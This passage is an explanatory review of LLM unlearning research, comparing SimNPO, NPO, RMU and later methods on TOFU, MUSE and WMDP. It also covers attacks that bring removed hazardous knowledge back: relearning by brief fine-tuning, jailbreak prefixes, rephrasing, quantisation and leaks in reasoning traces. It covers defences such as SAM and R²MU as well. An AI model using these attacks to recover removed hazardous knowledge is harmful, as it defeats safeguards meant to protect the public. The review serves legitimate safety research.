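Fan and colleagues also tested their account on artificial data, where they could control how difficult forgetting was. They trained a small GPT-2 model on sequences from Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. The retain sequences moved mostly among states 1 to 3, one group of forget sequences among 4 to 6, and another among 7 to 9. When one forget group had 5-step sequences instead of 20-step ones, NPO had to do more damage to the model's performance on the retain sequences to forget the short ones. When the model had never trained on one of the forget groups, NPO again treated the two groups less evenly than SimNPO did.

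### TOFU and the meaning of 0.99

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Existing models haven't learned about these authors, so researchers can teach a model about them and then train it to forget some. Retrain is also feasible, since here it means fine-tuning the same base model on only the authors it should keep. In the Forget05 task, the model must forget 5% of the data, or 200 questions.

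Forget quality is based on the truth ratio. For a question $q$, this compares the average probability of several wrong answers $\hat a_i$ with that of a paraphrased correct answer $\tilde a$, adjusting each for length:

$$R(q) = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_\theta(\hat a_i|q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{\pi_\theta(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in Retrain. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores covering the retained authors, real authors and facts about the world. ROUGE measures how closely the wording of the model's answers matches that of the correct answers. The results below are for LLaMA2-7B-chat.

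| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrain | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

A forget quality of 0.99 means that the test found almost no difference between two sets of truth ratios, not that the model has forgotten 99% of the material. NPO's 0.79 also passes comfortably. With 200 questions, the two p-values correspond to maximum gaps of roughly 4 and 6 percentage points between the cumulative distributions, so SimNPO's lead is smaller than it looks. A model can also fail the test when it has little to forget. In the experiment on memorisation, the starting model scored only 0.01 on the half of the forget set that it had never trained on.

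After SimNPO, ROUGE on the retain set, the authors the model was supposed to remember, fell from 0.98 to 0.54. Model utility largely fails to reflect this drop. On the larger Forget10 task, retain-set ROUGE was again 0.54, but model utility was 0.62, the same as before unlearning, because higher scores on real authors and world facts offset the loss.

The sample answers give some idea of how SimNPO differs from NPO. Asked for the name of an invented author born in Beijing, the SimNPO model gave a plausible false name, much as Retrain did. The NPO model wrote that the name was not disclosed, added the German word "Hinweis" ("note"), and repeated itself. On another question, both models repeated the word "running".

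### MUSE: too much News, too little of Books

MUSE tests unlearning on real text, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Verbatim memory measures how well the model continues a passage from the forget set, and knowledge memory measures how well it answers questions about the content. PrivLeak compares how easily a membership inference attack detects the forget set in the unlearned model and in Retrain. A PrivLeak of zero means there is no difference.

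| Measure | News: Retrain | News: SimNPO | Books: Retrain | Books: SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memory, forget set | 20.75 | 2.34 | 14.30 | 0.00 |
| Knowledge memory, forget set | 33.32 | 44.84 | 28.90 | 0.00 |
| Knowledge memory, retain set | 53.79 | 39.65 | 74.50 | 48.27 |
| PrivLeak | 0.00 | 72.93 | 0.00 | −19.82 |

(The paper's text gives −31.17 for the last figure.)

SimNPO did better than NPO, which scored 56.93 on knowledge of the News forget set and kept only 23.71 on the Books retain set. Fan and colleagues treat lower memory scores as better, but the comparison with Retrain, a model never trained on the forget set, shows that SimNPO removed too little knowledge of the News articles, even though it had almost stopped reproducing their wording. On Books it removed too much, and could answer nothing about the forget set, while Retrain still scored 28.90.

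*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports nearly the same pattern from an independent run. SimNPO scored 45.81 on knowledge of the News forget set and 0.00 on knowledge of the Books forget set, with 47.79 on the Books retain set. On News, SimNPO took about 31 minutes and NPO took under 4, but that NPO run left the model with no measurable knowledge of the retain set.

### SimNPO as a baseline

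The strongest outside support for SimNPO comes from Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared software framework for testing unlearning methods. They gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU, with a one-billion-parameter model and a 10% forget set. They tuned only on measures that don't require Retrain, because a developer who had Retrain would not need to unlearn anything. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns, and higher is better in every column.

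| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

SimNPO ranked first, just ahead of RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of forget-set text. SimNPO forgot almost exactly as much as Retrain, while NPO forgot more, which lowered its privacy score. Dorna and colleagues caution that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

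Later papers have used SimNPO as a baseline or built on it. *EvoMU* (2026) reports higher utility than SimNPO, its best baseline, at the same level of forgetting. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), SimNPO with an added regulariser performed best on both MUSE tasks.

Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026) reported less favourable results in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*. They measured retention by checking whether answers still contained the right specifics, such as names. On an eight-billion-parameter model with a 10% forget set, SimNPO scored 0.596 and NPO 0.604, while five of the other nine methods scored above 0.9. This is more consistent with the fall in ROUGE in Fan's own results than with the perfect utility score in *OpenUnlearning*, which came from a smaller model and broader measures. On MUSE News, SimNPO scored 0.491 for forgetting, against 0.908 for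 NPO.

### What stays in the model

Extraction strength measures how much of an answer a model can complete word for word after seeing the beginning. A score of 0.2 means the model can supply roughly the last fifth. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for a one-billion-parameter model after unlearning 5% of TOFU. SimNPO scored 0.21 on the forget set, compared with 0.73 before unlearning and 0.06 for a model never trained on TOFU. NPO scored 0.07, which means almost nothing could still be extracted.

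SimNPO preserved more of the retain set than NPO did, with an extraction strength of 0.49 compared with 0.13. NPO had removed most of the answers it was meant to keep along with the ones it was meant to forget. Zhou and colleagues partly fixed SimNPO's leak by removing the part of each forgetting update that would interfere with the retain set. This cut SimNPO's extraction strength on the forget set to 0.11 and raised it on the retain set to 0.53.

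In the same study, NPO had a privacy score of 0.95 and SimNPO 0.42 when 10% of the data was forgotten. *OpenUnlearning* ranked them in the opposite order, although both groups used the same framework and a model of the same size. Differences in tuning may explain the reversal, but it is difficult to say from this evidence which method is more private.

Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) questioned the metrics themselves in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*. They compared the probabilities that a model and the original open-source model give to the few tokens that carry the answer, such as a name, after correcting for the effect of the retained data. With 10% of a modified TOFU forgotten, SimNPO had the best p-value of six methods on LLaMA2-7B, but it was only about $10^{-30}$, compared with 1.0 for Retrain and about $10^{-33}$ for the model before unlearning.

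This can coexist with a forget quality near 1 because the truth ratio divides one probability by another, so it may barely change if right and wrong answers both become less likely. Miao and colleagues conclude that none of the methods fully removes the knowledge. They may be right, but a tiny p-value means only that two distributions differ, and a model that made the key tokens far too unlikely would also fail the test.

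Forget quality also depends on which version of the correct answer the test uses. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to unlearn 1% of TOFU. The base-10 logarithm of forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still recited answers it was meant to forget word for word. When they scored the model on the original answers instead of paraphrases, the logarithm fell to −31.05. A better score therefore need not mean that the model has forgotten more. This problem may not affect SimNPO's score, because −5.03 is still a clear failure, whereas a forget quality of 0.99 has a logarithm close to zero, and Cho and colleagues tested NPO but not SimNPO in their main TOFU experiments.

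Changing the wording of the question can expose the same weakness. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, wrote two sets of questions about the same scientific claims and unlearned one set at a time. With gradient ascent plus a retain loss, exact-match accuracy on computer-science claims fell from 94% to 58% on the targeted questions, but only from 89% to 88% on the others. They report that forgetting mostly stayed within the targeted set for all the methods they tried, including SimNPO. This is not very surprising, because SimNPO's loss lowers the probability of particular strings of tokens. That may also be why the model in the MUSE test could still answer questions about news articles it could no longer recite.

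## 2025 to 2026: can removed knowledge be kept from coming back?

In the SimNPO paper, Fan and colleagues also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model with about seven billion weights. The forget set was a collection of biosecurity texts. They tested the model on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice benchmark on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Retrain is not available for WMDP, so they measured what share of the biology questions the model got wrong. Each question has four options, so guessing gives an error of 75%. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also has four options per question, so guessing gives an accuracy of 25%.

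| Model | WMDP biology error, % | MMLU accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35 | 59 |
| RMU | 68 | 57 |
| NPO | 74 | 44 |
| SimNPO | 74 | 48 |

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) is the method that WMDP's creators recommend. It pushes the model's internal representation of forget-set text towards a random vector $u$ while holding its representation of other text in place:

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\|M_\theta(x) - c\,u\|_2^2, \qquad \ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\|M_\theta(x) - M_{\theta_o}(x)\|_2^2$$

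Here $M_\theta(x)$ is the output of one middle layer, $\theta_o$ are the original weights, and $c$ sets the size of the random vector.

NPO and SimNPO both reduced the model to guessing on the dangerous questions, but they also substantially weakened its general ability. The original model scored 34 points above guessing on MMLU. SimNPO lost 11 of those points and NPO lost 15. RMU lost only 2, which the authors attribute to it changing just three of the model's layers. They concede that some loss of ability is inevitable with SimNPO, especially on tasks like WMDP, because it still works by driving the model away from its trained state.

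Fan and colleagues also claimed that SimNPO makes forgotten material harder to bring back. They fine-tuned unlearned TOFU models on a fifth of the forget set, selecting either random answers or the shortest ones. In both cases, SimNPO's forget quality stayed above NPO's and fell more slowly. NPO did worst when fine-tuned on the shortest answers, which it had unlearned poorly to begin with. This is decent evidence that SimNPO resists relearning better than NPO, but the test data described invented authors, and SimNPO's forget quality still fell as fine-tuning went on.

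### Relearning

A relearning attack restores removed knowledge by briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model. The attacker needs the model's weights or a service that allows fine-tuning, so models that anyone can download are most at risk.

In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025), Fan, Jia and colleagues showed that a little fine-tuning can undo most of the effect of NPO on WMDP. One pass over 20 examples from the forget set cut the error from 74% to 57%. With 60 examples, the error fell to 37%, compared with 35% for the original model. Sixty biology passages are unlikely to teach a model most of what WMDP tests, so much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

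Other researchers had already raised this possibility. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* is a 2024 paper on the question by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Downgrade to Upgrade* that Deeb and Roger's kind of attack uses retained data from the same distribution as the forgotten data. With this design, a model that recovers facts absent from the fine-tuning data cannot simply have learned them again. Fan and Jia's group also cites *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, by Fazl Barez and others (2025), as pointing to weaknesses in robustness.

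In 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues attacked models unlearned on WMDP. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), they concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety fine-tuning, and that both mostly obscured knowledge instead of removing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists studies in which rephrasing a question or translating it into another language was enough to make unlearned models leak, without any fine-tuning.

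### Training against the worst small shift

AdvUnlearn had trained image generators against adversarial prompts. Fan and colleagues applied the same idea to an adversary who changes the weights. They add a shift $\delta$ to the weights, let the adversary choose the shift that raises the forget loss most, and train the model to keep the loss low anyway:

$$\min_\theta \left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho} \ell_f(\theta+\delta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)\right]$$

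The radius $\rho$ limits the size of the shift. The forget part of this objective is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers had developed to help ordinary models generalise.

For a small shift, the forget loss is approximately linear:

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \delta^\top\nabla\ell_f(\theta)$$

The last term is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient and uses the full radius, so the worst shift has a closed form:

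$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2}$$

Substituting this back gives

$$\ell_f^{\mathrm{SAM}}(\theta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2$$

SAM therefore penalises the steepness of the forget loss as well as its value. The derivative of the gradient norm is $Hv$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $v$ is the unit vector along the gradient. This links the penalty to curvature and explains why training should favour flat regions, where a small change to the weights has little effect on the loss.

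Calculating $H$ for billions of weights would be far too expensive. The algorithm instead takes each update in two steps. It computes the forget gradient and moves temporarily to $\theta+\delta^*$, then computes the forget gradient again at that point and applies it to the original weights, together with the usual retain gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left[\nabla\ell_f(\theta+\delta^*) + \lambda\nabla\ell_r(\theta)\right]$$

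The authors compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing the forget loss. Randomized smoothing averages the loss over random shifts instead of using the worst one. A gradient penalty adds the gradient-norm term directly to the loss. Curvature regularization penalizes the change in the gradient between the current weights and a nearby point. Weight averaging averages the weights from several stages of training.

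### How much SAM helps

The table gives WMDP biology error after relearning, in percent, with MMLU accuracy before the attack in the second column. Higher is better throughout.

| Method | MMLU | No attack | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 74 | 57 | 39 | 37 | 37 |
| NPO + SAM | 42 | 74 | 70 | 50 | 45 | 59 |
| NPO + randomized smoothing | 41 | 74 | 65 | 50 | 41 | 42 |
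| NPO + curvature regularization | 43 | 75 | 62 | 44 | 43 | 52 |
| NPO + gradient penalty | 45 | 73 | 61 | 44 | 43 | 43 |
| NPO + weight averaging | 46 | 74 | 69 | 45 | 40 | 43 |

If the original model's 35% counts as complete recovery, training on 20 examples undid 44% of NPO's effect but only 10% of the effect with SAM. Training on 60 examples undid 95% and 74%. SAM also resisted repeated passes over the same 20 examples much better than one pass over 60 different ones, although the amount of training was the same. An attacker with a varied set of texts would therefore recover more of the removed knowledge than one who reused a few.

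SAM itself lowered the MMLU score by 2 points, and NPO caused most of the loss of ability. RMU preserved a score of 57%, but SAM helped it little. RMU's error fell from 66% to 39% after 20 examples, and with SAM it was still only 42% after the same number. The authors suggest that RMU is fragile because it changes a few layers while an attacker can change all of them. In support of this, SAM worked better when it could shift layers 1 to 7 than when it was restricted to the three layers that RMU updates.

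The improvement on MUSE was modest. After relearning on News, verbatim memory returned to 56.57 with NPO and 51.47 with SAM, against 58.29 before unlearning. On Books, it returned to 67.52 with NPO and 58.38 with SAM, against 99.56. SAM helped in both cases, but the News model could again reproduce most of the text that unlearning was meant to remove.

SAM also helped in cases it was not designed for. It outperformed plain NPO when the authors fine-tuned the WMDP models on unrelated news stories, maths problems or film-review sentences, which is closer to what an ordinary user might do. It also resisted jailbreaks, prompts built to draw out forbidden answers. Adversarial prefixes sharply lowered NPO's WMDP error but did not affect NPO combined with SAM or randomized smoothing. Under attack, the NPO model's first few output tokens were still distributed much like the original model's, and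 the authors think this shallow forgetting let the jailbreaks work. Smoothing changed the distribution of those early tokens too.

### From small shifts to longer fine-tuning

The objective only considers shifts of length $\rho$ or less, and the authors normally set $\rho = 0.01$. Taken literally, this limits the combined length of the shift across all the weights the method perturbs. Spread evenly over seven billion weights, it comes to about $10^{-7}$ per weight. An early step of Adam, the usual optimiser, moves most weights by about the learning rate, so even at the lowest rate the authors used for unlearning, $2.5\times10^{-6}$, one step would be roughly twenty times as long as $\rho$ allows.

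The theory therefore explains very little about attacks that last even a few steps. SAM's protection against them is an experimental finding, and on WMDP it weakens as the number of examples grows. Raising $\rho$ does not solve the problem. On Books, $\rho = 0.1$ reduced verbatim memory after the attack from 58.38 to 52.96, but knowledge memory was slightly worse, and the model's score on the material it was meant to keep fell from 35.48 to 23.91 before any attack. The paper says such a large radius prevents effective forgetting, but both forget scores were still zero before the attack, so the visible damage was to retained knowledge.

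Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, tested the SAM method independently and found a larger cost. They tuned several methods until WMDP accuracy was near chance. MMLU was then 41.4% for Fan's method and 54.2% for their own, compared with 58.1% for the original model. SAUL also uses sharpness-aware updates, but it treats forgetting as a constraint:

$$\min_\theta L_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f(\theta) \ge \alpha$$

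Here $L_r$ and $L_f$ are the ordinary training losses on the retain and forget sets. Once the forget loss stays above the threshold $\alpha$, the algorithm can stop raising it and focus on the retain set. This probably explains some of the difference, though the two methods also differ in other ways. Fan's method had one advantage on MUSE Books, where its PrivLeak of −2.13 was much closer to the ideal of zero than SAUL's −16.66. Choi and colleagues caution that stability under small weight shifts does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks. Their comparison covers forgetting and utility, so it does not show whether SAUL would withstand relearning better than SAM.

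Newer defences have improved on SAM but have not settled whether removed knowledge can be kept from coming back. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that its method, PARS, left 61% less verbatim memory and 19% less knowledge memory than SAM after relearning. The gain was smaller for knowledge, which matters more for hazardous subjects. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes the comparison fairer by using models that start with nearly identical levels of forgetting, and finds that its added component reduces how much comes back. In *BLADE* (2026), both the proposed method and its rival PDU became less effective on TOFU after one relearning pass over the forget set.

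### Why a cruder optimiser can help

Fan is third author of *Downgrade to Upgrade*, led by Yicheng Lang. Lang and colleagues changed the optimiser but not the unlearning losses. Besides relearning, they tested quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Developers routinely quantise models, which can accidentally bring back unlearned text.

They found that optimisers working from less precise information often produced more durable forgetting. Some of these keep only the sign of each update and discard its size. The crudest, called zeroth-order methods, never calculate a gradient. They nudge all the weights in a random direction $u_i$, then in the opposite direction, and compare the two losses:

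$$\hat\nabla f(\theta) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{f(\theta+\mu u_i)-f(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the size of the nudge and $q$ is the number of directions. On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, $\mathbb{E}_u[f(\theta+\mu u)]$. A zeroth-order optimiser therefore performs a form of randomized smoothing even if the objective has no smoothing term.

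Zeroth-order updates are noisy, and unlearning with them alone was less thorough. The paper's hybrid method alternates blocks of Adam steps with blocks of zeroth-order steps, ending with a zeroth-order block. The results below are for NPO on MUSE Books. The relearning columns show scores before and after 100 steps.

| Optimiser | Verbatim memory after 4-bit quantisation | Forget-set knowledge, before → after relearning | Retain-set knowledge, before → after relearning |
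|---|---|---|---|
| Model before unlearning | 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Adam | 48.5 | 0 → 34.8 | 53.7 → 51.0 |
| SAM | 30.0 | 0 → 22.5 | 35.2 → 46.0 |
| Zeroth-order | 16.2 | 23.9 → 16.4 | 36.6 → 21.1 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 0 → 0 | 54.8 → 38.5 |

The hybrid's scores of zero are striking, and the method took 21.9 minutes, compared with 35.9 for SAM. The zeroth-order result is less impressive than it looks, because its forget-set score fell during an attack that should have raised it. Its retained knowledge fell too, so the fine-tuning was probably damaging the model generally. Even the original model lost knowledge under the same fine-tuning.

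The hybrid's result on Books also calls for caution, because the model was so damaged that it may have had little left to recover. It scored 28.4% on HellaSwag and 23.5% on ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science on which guessing would score about 25%. The original model scored 50.0% and 37.3%. NPO with Adam had already removed most of that ability, so the optimiser is not the main cause. The News result is more reassuring. Forget-set knowledge went from 35.9 to 32.0 under relearning with the hybrid, and from 48.2 to 50.0 with Adam, while the hybrid averaged 37.3 on three general tests, compared with 41.9 before unlearning.

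To find out why the optimisers differed, Lang and colleagues tested weights along a straight line between Adam's solution and each alternative. The scores stayed about the same on the way to the sign-based solutions, which suggests that these and Adam's solution lie in one broad valley of the loss. The scores changed on the way to the zeroth-order solution. The researchers take this as support for their hypothesis that zeroth-order training reaches a separate valley that is harder to disturb. On WMDP, the hybrid withstood relearning better than SAM, but the pure zeroth-order method did better than the hybrid under longer attacks.

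### Knowledge in the reasoning trace

In reasoning models, knowledge can also survive in the written reasoning. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used another language model, o3-mini, to check each reasoning trace on WMDP. A trace counted as a leak if it supplied relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right answer.

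After RMU, the smaller model answered only 30.71% of the questions correctly, but 19.71% of its traces still leaked. Forcing the model to begin with an empty reasoning section reduced leaks only to 18.85%. Penalising words such as "wait" and "but", which often connect steps of reasoning, left them at 19.56%.

The authors' remedy, R²MU, extends RMU to the traces themselves. It divides each forget-set text into $N$ segments, prompts the model to reason about each one, and pushes the representations of the resulting traces $r_i$ towards a random vector:

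$$\ell_{\mathrm{unthink}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|M_\theta(r_i)-c\,u\|_2^2\right]$$

Another term keeps the model's representations of worked maths solutions close to their original values. Without that term, the smaller model scored zero on all three reasoning tests. All figures below are percentages.

| Model | Leaking traces | Correct WMDP answers | Average on reasoning tests | MMLU |
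|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 72.49 | 61.82 | 52.74 | 53.00 |
| 8B, RMU | 19.71 | 30.71 | 49.47 | 46.00 |
| 8B, R²MU | 1.02 | 30.87 | 52.63 | 46.36 |
| 14B, original | 86.46 | 75.73 | 65.71 | 73.35 |
| 14B, RMU | 31.18 | 30.64 | 48.88 | 68.22 |
| 14B, R²MU | 0.00 | 30.71 | 63.00 | 68.44 |

R²MU nearly eliminated the leaks and kept most of the models' skill at maths and science problems. Wang and colleagues did not test whether adversarial prompts or further fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

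*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wendy Hui Wang, 2026) later used open-ended questions to test R²MU on models trained on information about invented authors. On 95 to 100% of questions about the forgotten authors, the 8B model's reasoning collapsed into incoherent or endlessly repeated text, often without reaching an answer. The original evaluation could have missed this failure because its leak test counted irrelevant content as success and its reasoning scores came from unrelated problems. It is unclear how often the WMDP models collapsed in the same way.

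REDaCT avoids the collapse by leaving the weights unchanged. A small classifier checks the trace sentence by sentence, and at the first leak the system cuts the trace off, inserts a learned vector and lets the model continue. With this method, the 8B model coherently refused every direct question about the forgotten authors, but took 5.9% longer on those questions. Maccoby and Wang describe this as mitigation rather than deletion. The method could suit a company that runs the model on its own servers, but anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the classifier.
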